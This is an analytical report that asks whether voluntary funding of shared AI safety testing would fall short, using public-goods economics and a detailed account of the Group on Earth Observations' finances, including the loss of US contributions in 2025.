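# Who pays for shared AI safety testing? What the Group on Earth Observations does and does not predict

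## The Group on Earth Observations, shared AI testing and the comparison between them

The Group on Earth Observations (GEO) is an intergovernmental body, founded in 2005, through which 117 members share data about the planet, such as satellite images, weather records, and readings from ocean buoys and seismometers. Members owe no dues. Donations from a few of them pay most of the cost of a small office in Geneva that coordinates their work.

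People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) also want to share resources. Companies, governments and researchers all need to find out what an AI model can do and how it fails, and they could share much of what they need for this, such as testing software, sets of test questions and records of past accidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for outside testing and shared incident reporting among the needs that recur across the field. If governments and companies rely on voluntary contributions to pay for these resources, GEO's twenty-year history may give some idea of what would happen, provided that the two cases are similar.

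### How GEO works

GEO came out of three summits. At the first, in Washington in July 2003, governments set up a temporary group co-chaired by the European Commission, Japan, South Africa and the United States. They gave it until February 2005 to draft a ten-year plan, according to *Towards a Global Earth Observation System of Systems (GEOSS)*. The second summit, in Tokyo in 2004, adopted a framework for the plan. The third, in Brussels in February 2005, endorsed the plan and made GEO a standing body by resolution, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported at the time. About sixty countries signed up to the plan. *Observing the Earth on a global scale*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, describes participation as "completely voluntary".

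The plan's goal was to build the Global Earth Observation System of Systems, or GEOSS. The satellites, buoys and ground stations belong to national and regional agencies such as NASA and the European Space Agency, not to GEO. GEOSS links these existing systems so that a user in one country can find and read data from another. This requires the agencies to accept common technical specifications for collecting, storing and sharing their data. By GEO's count in 2023, GEOSS gave access to more than 400 million open data resources from more than 190 providers.

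That figure reflects two different costs. Producing the data is enormously expensive, and the agencies pay for it from their own budgets. Linking the data takes a secretariat, which organises meetings, drafts the work programme, keeps the accounts and looks for money. The secretariat is tiny, and GEO's *Report of the Intersessional Executive Committee Meeting* (2025) records a cut from 18 people to 14 during that year. Anyone who calls GEO underfunded therefore has to specify whether they mean the satellites or the secretariat.

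Any member state of the United Nations may join GEO, as may the European Union. A state needs only to send the secretariat a letter from a minister or other cabinet-level official that declares its intention to join and endorses GEO's current strategy. International organisations, companies and charities can take part in lesser capacities, but only members make decisions. They do so in the Plenary, a meeting of senior officials held at least once a year. The *Rules of Procedure* (GEO, 2026) require the Plenary to act by consensus of the members present. Between meetings, an Executive Committee of 18 members gives direction. Africa, the Americas, Europe, and Asia and Oceania fill four seats each, and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, fills two. Four of the 18 members serve as co-chairs, two from developed countries and two from developing ones. A separate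 Programme Board examines the projects that members and organisations propose. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, hosts the secretariat, which follows the agency's staff and financial rules.

Because the Plenary decides by consensus, it could make payment compulsory only if the governments that would have to pay agreed.

### Four words for a contribution

Donations to GEO go into the GEO Trust Fund, which exists mainly to cover the secretariat's costs. Under the rules, members should "endeavour" to provide assured funding over several years, subject to their own budget systems, but they face no penalty if they don't. If a pledge does not arrive, the secretariat has to adjust its budget, draw on what is left in the fund, and ask the Executive Committee to approve the result. It may not authorise spending without money in hand.

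A *voluntary* contribution is one where the giver decides whether to pay, how much, and whether to pay again next year. An *assessed* contribution is one that membership obliges a state to make, in an amount set by an agreed formula. At the September 2025 meeting, China urged governments to give GEO a firmer legal basis so that it could move from voluntary to assessed contributions, which in China's view would make its income more stable and more adequate. The European Union did not support turning the secretariat into an independent legal entity in current conditions, and GEO is still funded by voluntary contributions.

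An *earmarked* contribution is one that the donor restricts to a named purpose. A grant earmarked for mapping droughts cannot be spent on a bookkeeper, even if the office badly needs one. At the same meeting, a consultant to the secretariat proposed raising about $10 million from private donors for a chat-based AI tool, and Germany worried that new projects might add new work without closing the existing gap. A quarter of the money would have gone to the Trust Fund for project management, training and testing, and the rest to outside firms for the tool and its computing.

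Contributions *in kind* are labour or goods. At GEO they are usually secondments, in which a government lends an employee to the secretariat and keeps paying the salary. China offered secondments when it heard of the staff cuts.

These labels overlap. A voluntary gift may be earmarked or unconditional, and it may come as cash or as seconded staff. A body with little cash may therefore have more support than its cash accounts show, or it may have a large total income and still be unable to pay its core staff.

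### What there is to share in AI testing

A collection of tools and bodies supports AI testing, but no single organisation does for it what GEO does for Earth data. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines these tools and bodies broadly, as systems and processes outside an AI system that help people do research and development on its safety, including computing hardware. The comparison with GEO concerns one part of this, shared evaluation infrastructure, which means the testing software, benchmarks, testing bodies and incident databases that many parties use to judge AI systems.

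Testing software puts an evaluation's questions to a model, records the answers and scores them. The UK's AI Safety Institute built one example, Inspect, and released it for others to use. Such software saves testers from each writing their own and makes one laboratory's results easier for another to interpret, but it contains no assessment of any model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, is a benchmark for the risks of AI models, including the risk that a model will comply with a harmful request. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced it, argues that well-designed standard benchmarks give everyone a common protocol and keep the quality of assessment consistent. Customers learn very little when two companies each write their own safety test and report a pass.

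The UK institute (now the AI Security Institute) is also a public testing body, meaning a government office whose staff test models themselves. In December 2024, it and its American counterpart published the results of their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. Such a body costs more than software because it needs skilled people to test every new model.

Incident databases collect reports of harm or near-harm that AI systems have caused. The clearest example is the AI Incident Database. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that classifies more than 1,400 of the database's incidents. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing databases rely on news articles. Most events that never made the news are therefore missing, and these may be the ones a regulator would want to know about.

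Some shared AI testing already resembles GEOSS, in which GEO's members link existing national systems. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, ran a pilot of joint testing, it used Inspect together with Project Moonshot, a similar platform from Singapore. A single country had built each platform, and as Bucknall and colleagues note, neither was a product of international cooperation.

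*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund the infrastructure for testing the most capable models as a public good, as they fund measurement standards, and that the law should protect it from the organisations whose systems it tests.

### Public goods and free riding

"Public good" in that proposal is a term from economics, and it means something narrower than "good for the public". Two properties define it.

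A good is *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A sandwich is rival because once one person eats it, nobody else can. The light from a street lamp is non-rival because one pedestrian's use of it doesn't make it dimmer for the next. A good is *excludable* if its holder can keep chosen people from using it. A cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, but no one could practicably light a pavement for subscribers only. A *public good*, such as street lighting, is both non-rival and non-excludable. A film in a half-empty cinema is a *club good* because the audience can share it at little loss to one another and the cinema can keep everyone else out. A good can benefit the public without being a public good in this sense, as bread does.

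*Free riding* means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose ten households on a lane agree to fund a lamp through voluntary contributions. Each household will have the light whether or not it contributes, and can see that its own money makes little difference. Each therefore has some reason to give less than the light is worth to it, and the lane may end up with a dim lamp or none, even if nobody means any harm.

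Data and software are non-rival almost by nature, because copying a file does not use it up. Whether they are excludable is partly a matter of choice. A password would keep people out of a weather archive just as well as out of a benchmark, and much of the data in GEOSS is open because governments have agreed to leave it open. In AI, safety might be a public good even if a particular test is not. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) has a chapter on which things in AI qualify as public goods.

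### The argument from GEO to AI

With these terms in place, the argument that GEO's record predicts trouble for shared AI testing runs as follows.

1. Goods open to all are underfunded when payment for them is voluntary.
2. GEO is such a case, and it has been underfunded.
3. Shared AI evaluation resembles GEO in the respects that matter.
4. So shared AI evaluation will be underfunded too, if payment for it is voluntary.

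In this report, "underfunded" means what economists call under-contribution, where total payment stops below the level at which one more unit of the good would cost as much as it is worth to all its users together. Under-contribution is chronic if it lasts for years. A missed budget is weaker evidence of it than it seems, because the budget may have been too generous, and an office that meets its budget in full can still be underfunded if that budget was far too small.

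Premise 1 is a general claim, so open goods that voluntary payment supplies in plenty would count against it. This could happen in at least two ways. One user may gain enough from the good to pay for all of it alone. Or the good may be a by-product of something its provider wanted anyway, as when a shopkeeper lights a window to sell hats and the light also falls on the pavement. Economists call this a joint product, and the data from a satellite that a government launches to forecast its own weather may be another example.

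The second premise can be checked against the record. It would be false if donations kept pace with the work that members wanted from GEO. It would also be weaker if donations fell short for some reason other than free riding. In September 2025, for example, the United States told the Executive Committee that it was reviewing its membership of international organisations, and a donor that withdraws from international bodies in general is not obviously doing so to free ride on the others. The premise might also be true of GEO's secretariat but false of its data, in which case the two would need separate answers.

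The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A company that builds AI models can refuse access to them, and the owner of a benchmark can keep its questions secret, so some of what is to be shared may be closer to the cinema, which can exclude people, than to the street lamp, which cannot. Companies also have a direct interest in their test results, since a bad result can reduce sales or draw a regulator's attention. Some sharing is risky in itself. Bucknall and colleagues observe that techniques for getting the best performance from a model in a test can also be used to improve the model, and that testing its skill at cyberattack may require sensitive information. They think general frameworks such as Inspect largely avoid these problems. Shared testing could therefore resemble GEO in its software but not in its most dangerous tests. Not every difference from GEO would improve the outlook. A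 provider that can exclude users can charge them, which should ease the shortage, but a company with a stake in the results may pay readily for tests and then withhold the unwelcome findings.

Conclusion 4 applies only when payment is voluntary. Shared testing that ran on donations and grew for years in step with the need would refute it, but a tax-funded testing body would not. The inference also has a problem. If premise 1 always holds, the argument does not need GEO, because shared AI evaluation would be underfunded simply because it is open to all and relies on voluntary payment. If premise 1 holds only sometimes, GEO is a single case, and it supports a prediction about AI evaluation only to the extent that the same causes are at work in both. GEO can add detail to the general theory about how a shortage develops, such as which donors pay, what they will pay for, and what is cut first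 when one of them stops.

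## Why voluntary payment for a public good falls short

Whether voluntary payment leaves open goods underfunded depends on how much funding would be enough. Economists usually answer that with a theory Paul Samuelson published in 1954, which he traced back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

An ordinary good makes the contrast clear. A baker should bake one more loaf if the person who will eat it values it at more than it costs. A street lamp lights the whole lane at once, so the value of a slightly brighter lamp is what it is worth to the first household, plus what it is worth to the second, and so on down the lane. The lamp has the right brightness when that sum equals the cost of making it slightly brighter. This is Samuelson's condition:

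value of one more unit to user 1 + value to user 2 + … = cost of one more unit

A household that decides alone what to give pays the whole cost of any extra light it buys but counts only its own benefit, so it stops once another dollar of light is worth less than a dollar to it.

### An example with four states

Suppose four states can pay for a shared service, such as an archive of weather records they can all read. Call their total spending G, in millions of dollars. Each state gains 2v√G minus its own payment, where v measures how much it values the service. The square root makes each additional million worth less than the one before. One large state has a v of 2, and three small states each have a v of 1.

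With gains of this form, an extra dollar of spending is worth v/√G dollars to a state. The large state therefore pays until 2/√G falls to 1, at G = 4. A small state would pay only until G = 1, and the large state's spending already exceeds that, so the small states pay nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no state can do better by changing only its own payment.

At G = 4, another dollar would bring the large state one dollar of benefit and each of the three small states fifty cents, so the four states are passing up $2.50 in benefits for one dollar of spending. Samuelson's condition, that the states' combined benefit from another dollar equals one dollar, holds only where 5/√G = 1, at G = 25.

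| What the states do | G | Large state nets | Each small state nets | All four net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| The large state stops paying | 1 | 4 | 2, minus its share of the 1 | 9 |
| All agree on the best total and share the cost in proportion to v | 25 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| One small state leaves the agreement and the rest carry on | 16 | 8 | 4 if it stays, 8 if it left | 24 |

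When each state decides alone how much to spend, total spending reaches only 16 per cent of the best level. But because the first few millions do the most good, the states still get 64 per cent of the possible net benefit, so even a badly underfunded service can be well worth having.

Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, used the same kind of payoff for two people and got the same outcome, in which the one who likes the good more pays for all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a simpler model with a worse outcome. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if one pays alone, that person loses 50 while the other gains 100, so neither pays and they have no station. Unlike Bob and Sally, who must buy a whole station or none, the four states can buy a little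 of their service, so they end up with too little rather than nothing.

The exact gap between 4 and 25 comes from the square root in the formula, so it does not forecast the gap for any real body. The formula also assumes that a state's wealth does not affect how much it values the good. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, calls that assumption unrealistic because it implies that rich communities would choose the same public goods as poor ones. The finding that the total is too low is more robust, since it holds as long as each payer bears the full cost of what it adds and the others would value more of the good.

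An agreement to share the cost would make all four states better off, but the small states have a reason to leave it. If the four agree to spend 25 and share the cost in proportion to v, the large state pays 10 and each small state pays 5. The large state then nets 10 and each small state nets 5, whereas each netted 4 without the agreement. But if one small state leaves and the other three carry on, those three will spend 16, the amount that suits them best, and the leaver will net 8 without paying anything. A second small state can then net 4 by staying or 6 by leaving. The last can net 3 by staying or 4 by leaving, and once it leaves, each state nets 4 again.

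A state gains by leaving only because the others carry on. If the agreement lapsed as soon as anyone left, a small state would get 5 by staying and 4 by leaving, so it would stay. Some pledging schemes rely on this. Voluntary coalitions without such a rule tend to stay smaller than would be best for everyone. *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS* (Heumesser, 2008) found the same tendency in models of countries cooperating on Earth observation.

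### Why the largest member pays most

When each of the four states decides alone, the large one pays the whole cost and gets 40 per cent of the benefit. The economist Mancur Olson thought this was typical of groups with a common purpose and called it the exploitation of the great by the small.

Olson's best-known test of the idea was a study of NATO with Zeckhauser. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that the two men spent the summer of 1965 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, assigned to find an argument that would persuade America's NATO allies to spend more on defence. They disappointed their superiors by concluding that the United States was already getting about as much help as it should expect. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, reason that if two allies differ only in size, the one that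 is twice as big gains twice as much from each unit of shared protection, so it keeps paying after the smaller ally no longer finds more protection worth the money. Size here means how much a country values the good, so a small country on the enemy's border could count as large.

The large member also can't easily bargain its way out. Threatening to withhold its contribution puts at risk the thing it values most, and even if the threat works, a small ally won't add much money. It might do better to bind itself in advance to paying nothing. In the example, the small states would then pay 1 between them, and the large state would net 4, the same as if it paid for everything. If v were 1.9 instead of 2, the large state would net 3.8 this way, slightly more than the 3.61 it would net by paying for everything. Varian shows that the total is typically lower when payers commit in turn than when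 they choose at the same time, because an early mover can leave the others to pay. That matters for any fund whose donors announce their pledges one after another.

The data from the 1960s mostly fit. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies and by the share of national output they spent on defence. The United States came first on both, spending 9 per cent, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation across all 14 was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. At the United Nations, where some members fall behind on their assessed contributions, larger members tended to pay a higher share of what they owed in 1961, with a correlation of 0.40 across 97 members. For foreign aid, one set of figures showed a strong correlation, but the correlation in another was not statistically significant.

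These correlations are moderate, and there are exceptions. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-highest rate of defence spending, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The American figure is similarly ambiguous, because it includes forces that the United States wanted for its own purposes around the world as well as for NATO. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008), a critique of the alliance theory, finds that the meaning of the free-riding claim "remains very much in doubt" more than twenty years later.

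NATO's shared infrastructure provides a better test. Members paid for their own armies, but they split the cost of common pipelines and supply depots by negotiated percentages, so each further dollar of pipeline cost a member only its percentage. For this spending the pattern reversed, and smaller economies paid a larger share of their income than bigger ones did (a correlation of −0.54). The comparison isn't clean, because the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries. But the theory does predict a change of this kind, even if no member becomes more generous, because sharing the cost changes the price each member pays for one more unit. If a small state in the example pays one fifth of every dollar the group spends, it will want spending to rise until 1/√G equals 1/5, at G = 25. The large state, which pays two fifths, wants the same total.

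For this reason Olson and Zeckhauser thought it pointless to lecture small members about fairness. Small members pay little because paying more is not in their interest, and only a different payment rule would change that.

### What the other payers do when one changes its payment

Suppose a fundraiser persuades one of the small states to pay 1. The large state can now reach the total it wants by paying 3 instead of 4, so it does. The archive is no better off, and the small state has in effect given its money to the large one. New gifts raise the total only if together they exceed 4.

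In 1983 the economist Peter Warr proved that moving income among those who pay for a public good leaves the total they contribute unchanged, a result known as *neutrality*. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended it. Suppose two states pay 10 and 6 into a fund, and 2 of income is moved from the first to the second. The first cuts its payment to 8 and the second raises its payment to 8. The fund still holds 16, and each state has as much left to spend on itself as before. Both were content with that combination earlier, so neither has a reason to change it.

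According to Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, neutrality holds only if the transfer is between states that already pay and is not so big that one of them stops paying. A transfer from non-payers to payers can increase spending on the shared good. If two non-payers each give 1 to the only payer, the payer is 2 richer and will normally spend some of that on the shared good. If the addition is worth more than 1 to each non-payer, all three are better off. The non-payers have to act together, however, because neither would gain by giving alone.

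Taxing existing donors to supply the good does little to increase it. If the tax is no more than they were already giving, they cut their gifts by the same amount. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this result among the surprises of the 1986 paper. Similarly, a new donor to an international fund might replace an old donor's money instead of adding to it.

The same reasoning applies when a payer leaves. In the example, G falls from 4 to 1 because no remaining state values the service enough to take over. If there had been two large states, the second would have taken over when the first left and the total would have stayed at 4, though the best total would have been 36. A fund's total can therefore hold steady after a major donor leaves and still be far too small.

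A model in which payers care only about the total contributed fails badly for charity. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that under this model the fraction of people who give should shrink towards zero as the population grows, which does not match how people actually give. Bernheim (1986) likewise found that the assumption has untenable implications. People seem to care about their own giving as well as about what it buys. Governments may have comparable motives, such as prestige or a voice in how an organization spends its money. If so, a new donor's gift would displace only part of what others give, and complete displacement would be an extreme case.

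### Totals, best efforts and weakest links

So far, every dollar has counted equally, whoever paid it, but some public goods don't work that way. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compares goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts with goods that depend only on the smallest effort or only on the largest. A dyke around an island is a weakest-link good, because the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. The search for a vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, because one good vaccine can serve everyone and a second, weaker one adds little.

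Weakest-link goods leave less room for free riding. Suppose that each of the four states maintains a quarter of the archive, and that the useful size of the whole is four times the smallest quarter. If a small state spends a dollar less on its own quarter, a dollar spent on each of the other three is now wasted too. It will therefore pay up to 4 for its quarter if the others do the same. G can then reach 16, compared with 4 when only the sum mattered, and the best total is still 25. But no state gains from contributing more than the lowest of the others, so each has to trust the others to contribute. If all four expect low contributions, they will all contribute little, and any level of G between zero and 16 can persist.

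With a best-shot good, a small contribution is wasted once somebody makes a larger one. In the earlier case, a small state pays 1. When contributions add up, the large state can raise the total to 4 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 5. When only the largest contribution counts, the large state has to pay the full 4 and nets 4, no more than it would get by relying on the small state's contribution. The group could easily stay at 1. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed that people free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods.

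Shared data and shared tests include goods of all these kinds. A collection of ocean measurements grows with each country's buoys, so it is roughly a sum. A common data format is closer to a weakest link, because one agency that ignores it leaves a gap in every map that needs its records. Testing software such as Inspect is closer to a best shot, since one good platform can serve everybody. A single willing payer is enough to provide a best-shot good, but several capable payers may each wait for another to do it.

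### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested free riding in the laboratory since the 1970s. In a typical game, four players receive 20 tokens each and secretly decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if all four put in everything, and with 20 if nobody puts in anything. But a player who keeps all 20 while the others put in everything ends up with 44, and the others get 24. Each token in the pot returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who put it in, so a player earns the most by putting in nothing, whatever the others do.

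People contribute more than that. In the first round, average contributions across many experiments are usually 40 to 60 per cent of players' tokens. When the same game is repeated for about ten rounds, the average falls, often to a fifth or less, though seldom to zero. One common explanation is that many players are willing to contribute as long as others do, and cut back when they see that some don't.

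Contributions tend to hold steady or rise when players can punish one another. In these versions of the game, players see what each person gave after every round and can spend their own tokens to fine others. Some groups come close to giving the maximum. Many players pay to fine others, though someone who cared only about money never would, least of all in the last round. But fines use up tokens, so a group that plays only a few rounds can finish poorer than one with no punishment. In some places, players also fine people who gave generously, not just those who gave little.

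Players also contribute considerably more if they can discuss the game beforehand, even though nobody can enforce a promise and standard theory predicts that promises won't matter. The effect is strongest when small groups meet face to face.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this experimental work challenges the standard analysis to some extent. It mainly challenges the predicted amount of free riding, because contributions decline over repeated rounds roughly as the theory would lead one to expect. Students contributing tokens in a laboratory are very different from finance ministries. Officials spend public money, answer to a legislature, and may have left their posts by the time their promises fall due. Still, GEO's members resemble players who can talk to one another but cannot impose fines. The laboratory evidence suggests that such a group should raise some money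 but have trouble sustaining contributions.

### When voluntary payment is enough

A voluntary fund raises close to the right amount when one user gets most of the benefit. If the three small states each had a v of 0.1, the large state would still pay 4, and the best total would be only 5.29, so the fund would fall short by about a quarter.

Private gains also encourage contributions to a public good. Portugal's army was a joint product because it served Portugal's own purposes and NATO could also count on it. Sacks (2021) modeled goods such as open-source software, where programmers gain status from the code they give away. In the model, status-seeking reduces free riding and can lead contributors to produce more than is worthwhile. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that some suspicion among allies may strengthen an alliance, since countries that distrust each other keep larger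 armies.

In an emergency, a country can also keep up its own contribution when its allies contribute more. When America mobilised between 1941 and 1944, Britain received far more help than before, and by the logic of the four states it should have cut back. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain maintained or even increased its own war effort. A country in extreme danger may want all the defence it can get, including whatever its allies provide for free.

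The theory predicts much less trouble with a club good. A small state would gain nothing by leaving the agreement if it lost access to the archive as a result.

### Signs of free riding in real accounts

If members of a voluntary fund free ride, its accounts may show a low total, few payers, and a collapse when a payer leaves. All three signs appear with the four states, which spend 4 when they should spend 25. One of the four pays, and when that state stops paying, the total drops by three quarters.

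A low total is the hardest to establish, because nobody can look up a government's v. Asking won't help much either, since a government that expects a bill in proportion to its answer has a reason to understate how much it values the service. A practical substitute is to compare what members say they need with what they pay for. NATO's members, for example, repeatedly failed to supply the number of divisions they had declared necessary. But this evidence has the same weakness as a missed budget, because a delegate gives up nothing by approving an ambitious plan.

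Funding suggests free riding when one state's share of the cost far exceeds its share of the benefit, while other states that could afford to contribute use the service and pay nothing. A short list of payers is weaker evidence, because rich states would also pay most under a fair system of taxation. In the example, the large state receives 40 per cent of the benefit, so if it paid 40 per cent of the cost, its share would match its benefit.

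When a donor leaves, the useful measure is how much of the lost money the others replace. The three small states replace 1 of the missing 4. A gap that lasts for years suggests that none of the remaining members values the service as much as the donor that left, but a gap of a single year may only mean that ministries had already fixed their budgets. If two donors valued the service equally, one would replace the money lost when the other left, but the fund could still be much too small.

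All of this assumes that the states that don't pay benefit from the service. A government that gives nothing because it has no use for the data isn't free riding, and its absence from the donor list isn't evidence of a shortage. Identifying free riders therefore requires knowing who uses the data as well as who pays.

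## Who has paid for the Group on Earth Observations

According to GEO's accounts, 14 members paid a total of 4.68 million Swiss francs into the Trust Fund in 2024, and about a hundred others paid nothing. The United States gave 1.93 million, or 41 per cent. The United States and the European Union together gave about 65 per cent, which implies that the EU gave roughly 1.1 million. The other twelve contributors gave about 1.6 million in total. The accounts do not show who benefits from GEO's work.

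These are small sums for governments. If 117 members split the 2024 total equally, each would pay 40,000 francs, which is less than one official's annual salary in many of the richer countries.

The figures cover the money that runs the secretariat. GEO's *Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025) list three other funds, which pay for projects on crop monitoring, land degradation and a global atlas of ecosystems. Only a little of the money donated to those funds reaches the secretariat, as administrative fees.

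| Millions of Swiss francs | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, if the United States pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat's budget | 4.64 | 5.0 (draft, March 2025) | 4.3 (proposal, September 2025) |
| Income from the United States | 1.93 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Income from all other sources | 2.75 | about 3.2 | about 3.2 |
| Total income | 4.68 | about 3.5 | about 3.2 |

The last column shows the secretariat's worst case for 2026. If no American money came, the secretariat expected a gap of up to 1.1 million francs in a budget of 4.3 million, which implies about 3.2 million from everyone else.

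### Few payers, many members

Only 14 of the 117 members have paid, but it matters more whether the United States' share of the cost exceeds its share of the benefit. Nobody has measured the benefit, so its shares of world output and the United Nations' regular budget serve as rough substitutes. The United States pays 41 per cent of the cost, which is high compared with its roughly one-quarter share of world output and its 22 per cent assessed share of the UN budget. However, the UN scale reflects ability to pay, and a country with as many scientists, insurers and farmers as the United States may get more than 22 per cent of the value of shared Earth data.

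The count of 14 also leaves out some governments that pay indirectly. France, Germany and Italy are GEO members alongside the EU, whose budget they help to fund. An EU member state that gives GEO nothing directly has still paid a little through the EU.

Most of the remaining members are not rich, and they can join by sending a letter, without paying. GEO's *Report 65th Executive Committee Meeting* (2025) mentions 13 more countries that had consulted the secretariat about joining. If all 13 joined on the usual terms, membership would grow by a ninth, but income might not grow. That would not necessarily hurt anyone, since a new member that uses existing data takes nothing from the others, though it adds to the work of the staff who support members.

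Some governments may not pay because nobody there is following GEO's work. Each member names a senior official, called a Principal, to deal with GEO, and in May 2025 the Executive Committee discussed what to do about Principals who had become inactive. By then the secretariat had written directly to ministers. According to GEO's *Report 66th Executive Committee Meeting* (2025), the replies confirmed that governments valued GEO's mission but showed that it needed more political visibility and better coordination between ministries. South Africa raised its contribution after this campaign. A government that starts paying when somebody writes to the right minister probably had not carefully calculated how much others would give. It was still free riding, because it used the service while others paid, but unlike a small state in the four-state example, it could be persuaded by a letter.

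China raised another obstacle at the same meeting, which is that getting approval for a voluntary payment is different from getting approval for a mandatory one. An official who asks a finance ministry for a mandatory payment can point to an obligation, but one who asks for a donation has to justify it every year over everything else the ministry could fund. A ministry could refuse the donation without considering whether other countries will pay.

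### The loss of American money in 2025

American support came from NASA, the State Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). By March 2025, the secretariat considered more than 40 per cent of its funding uncertain. It gave the Executive Committee four scenarios, with income shortfalls of 10 to 42 per cent. GEO did not name the donors behind the scenarios, but the largest shortfall almost exactly matches the American share in 2024.

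The secretariat had little room for a loss on that scale. It had based its staffing plan for 2025 and 2026 on income staying at the 2024 level, and could absorb a shortfall of only about 12 to 15 per cent before changing the staff structure. In May, the European Commission asked for news of the American money, but the secretariat had no news to give.

GEO projected income of about 5.2 million francs for 2025 but received about 3.5 million, a third less. Recorded American payments fell by 1.66 million, or 86 per cent, from 1.93 million in 2024. In September 2025, NOAA still owed its contributions for both 2024 and 2025, and the State Department owed its contribution for 2025. If the 2024 figure includes NOAA's unpaid contribution, the United States paid less than 1.93 million that year, and its payments fell by less than 1.66 million.

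The secretariat cut four of its 18 posts. GEO's *Report of the Intersessional Executive Committee Meeting (Virtual)* (2025) records that staff travel also fell by 80 per cent, all training stopped, and from 1 October the office had nobody left in communications and partnerships. That team had worked with the consultant who was trying to find new donors. The director called the situation an "existential crisis".

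At the end of 2024, GEO's assets exceeded its liabilities by 1.45 million francs. The World Meteorological Organization held almost 7.5 million francs on GEO's behalf, more than a year and a half of the secretariat's spending. But GEO had received about 4.5 million francs, mostly for new projects, under agreements whose conditions it had not yet met. It also owed present and former staff 3.3 million in benefits, mainly health insurance after retirement.

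The restricted money had grown by about three quarters during 2024, from 2.6 million to 4.5 million. Donors were committing more to projects just before the office that supports those projects lost a third of its expected income. Norway or a private foundation can point to an atlas of ecosystems as something it helped to make, but it would get little credit for paying a coordinator's salary, so a project is closer to a joint product.

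For 2026, the secretariat proposed a plan called "Invest to Deliver". It would spend up to 1.1 million francs of its reserves to keep 14 staff for another year while it looked for new donors, and would review the results at the end of September 2026. That amount was about three quarters of GEO's net assets at the end of 2024, so GEO could hardly afford to do this twice. The secretariat warned that the alternative, cutting staff at once, would start a downward spiral in which a smaller office does less for members and so attracts less money.

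Committee members did not agree immediately. South Africa wanted safeguards and a list of confirmed contributions, Germany asked how GEO would rebuild the reserves, and China wanted a report on the rules for using them. The EU accepted that the secretariat might need its reserves, but wanted a staffing plan in line with "real budget figures". GEO (2025) later announced that the committee had approved a draft interim budget for 2026 at its meeting on 28 and 29 October. The budget was interim because Germany had objected to letting the committee take over final approval from the Plenary, which meets only in the middle of the year.

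### What the other donors replaced

Income from all other sources rose by about 0.46 million francs in 2025, which replaced roughly 28 per cent of the missing American money. Some of the increase was earmarked, so the secretariat could not spend all of it on the posts it was losing. As the theory predicts, the remaining payers gave somewhat more but left most of the gap unfilled. In the four-state example, the small states replace 1 of the missing 4, or 25 per cent. The two percentages are close only by coincidence, since the example's numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

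One year is a short time to judge these governments by, and several might have paid more sooner if their budgets had allowed it. The EU and South Africa paid more in 2025. Germany could not say much until the middle of the year because it was forming a new government, and in September it was still looking for a way to give more. South Korea's space agency had asked its finance ministry to double the country's contribution and did not expect an answer until December. Armenia was considering its first cash payments. Japan and Australia promised to pay what they had planned, and China promised to keep its contribution stable.

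The increases may also have been unrelated to the American cuts. The EU, for example, pays partly through Horizon Europe, its research programme, which sets its spending well in advance. If the EU would have raised its contribution anyway, the true rate of replacement was below 28 per cent. Contributions for 2026 are a fairer test, because by the autumn of 2025 every government on the committee knew the size of the shortfall and had time to ask for money. The secretariat's worst case assumed no further increase from anyone.

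China spent far more on carrying out GEO's work programme at home than anyone paid into the Trust Fund. In May 2025 it reported 132 million yuan (about 15 million francs) for this work, and in September it announced another round of about $8 million. This spending may produce data that everyone can use, as do the satellites that other members fund from their national budgets. But it does not fund the secretariat, and China decides how to spend the money.

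### Free riding and a political decision

The United States had paid more than any other member before it stopped in 2025. At the time, it was reviewing its membership of international organisations in general, and Congress had not finished the federal budget. The government was also asking GEO to change the wording of its strategy to fit new national priorities. None of this suggests that US officials stopped paying because they could rely on other donors, so not all of the 2025 loss should be counted as evidence of free riding. A government with these concerns might also leave a body with compulsory dues, or stop paying them.

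Nonpayment has the same effect on the fund whatever the motive. In September 2025 the United States was still a co-chair of GEO, took part in the budget discussion and owed money for 2024 and 2025. An outsider could not tell this apart from free riding by looking only at the accounts.

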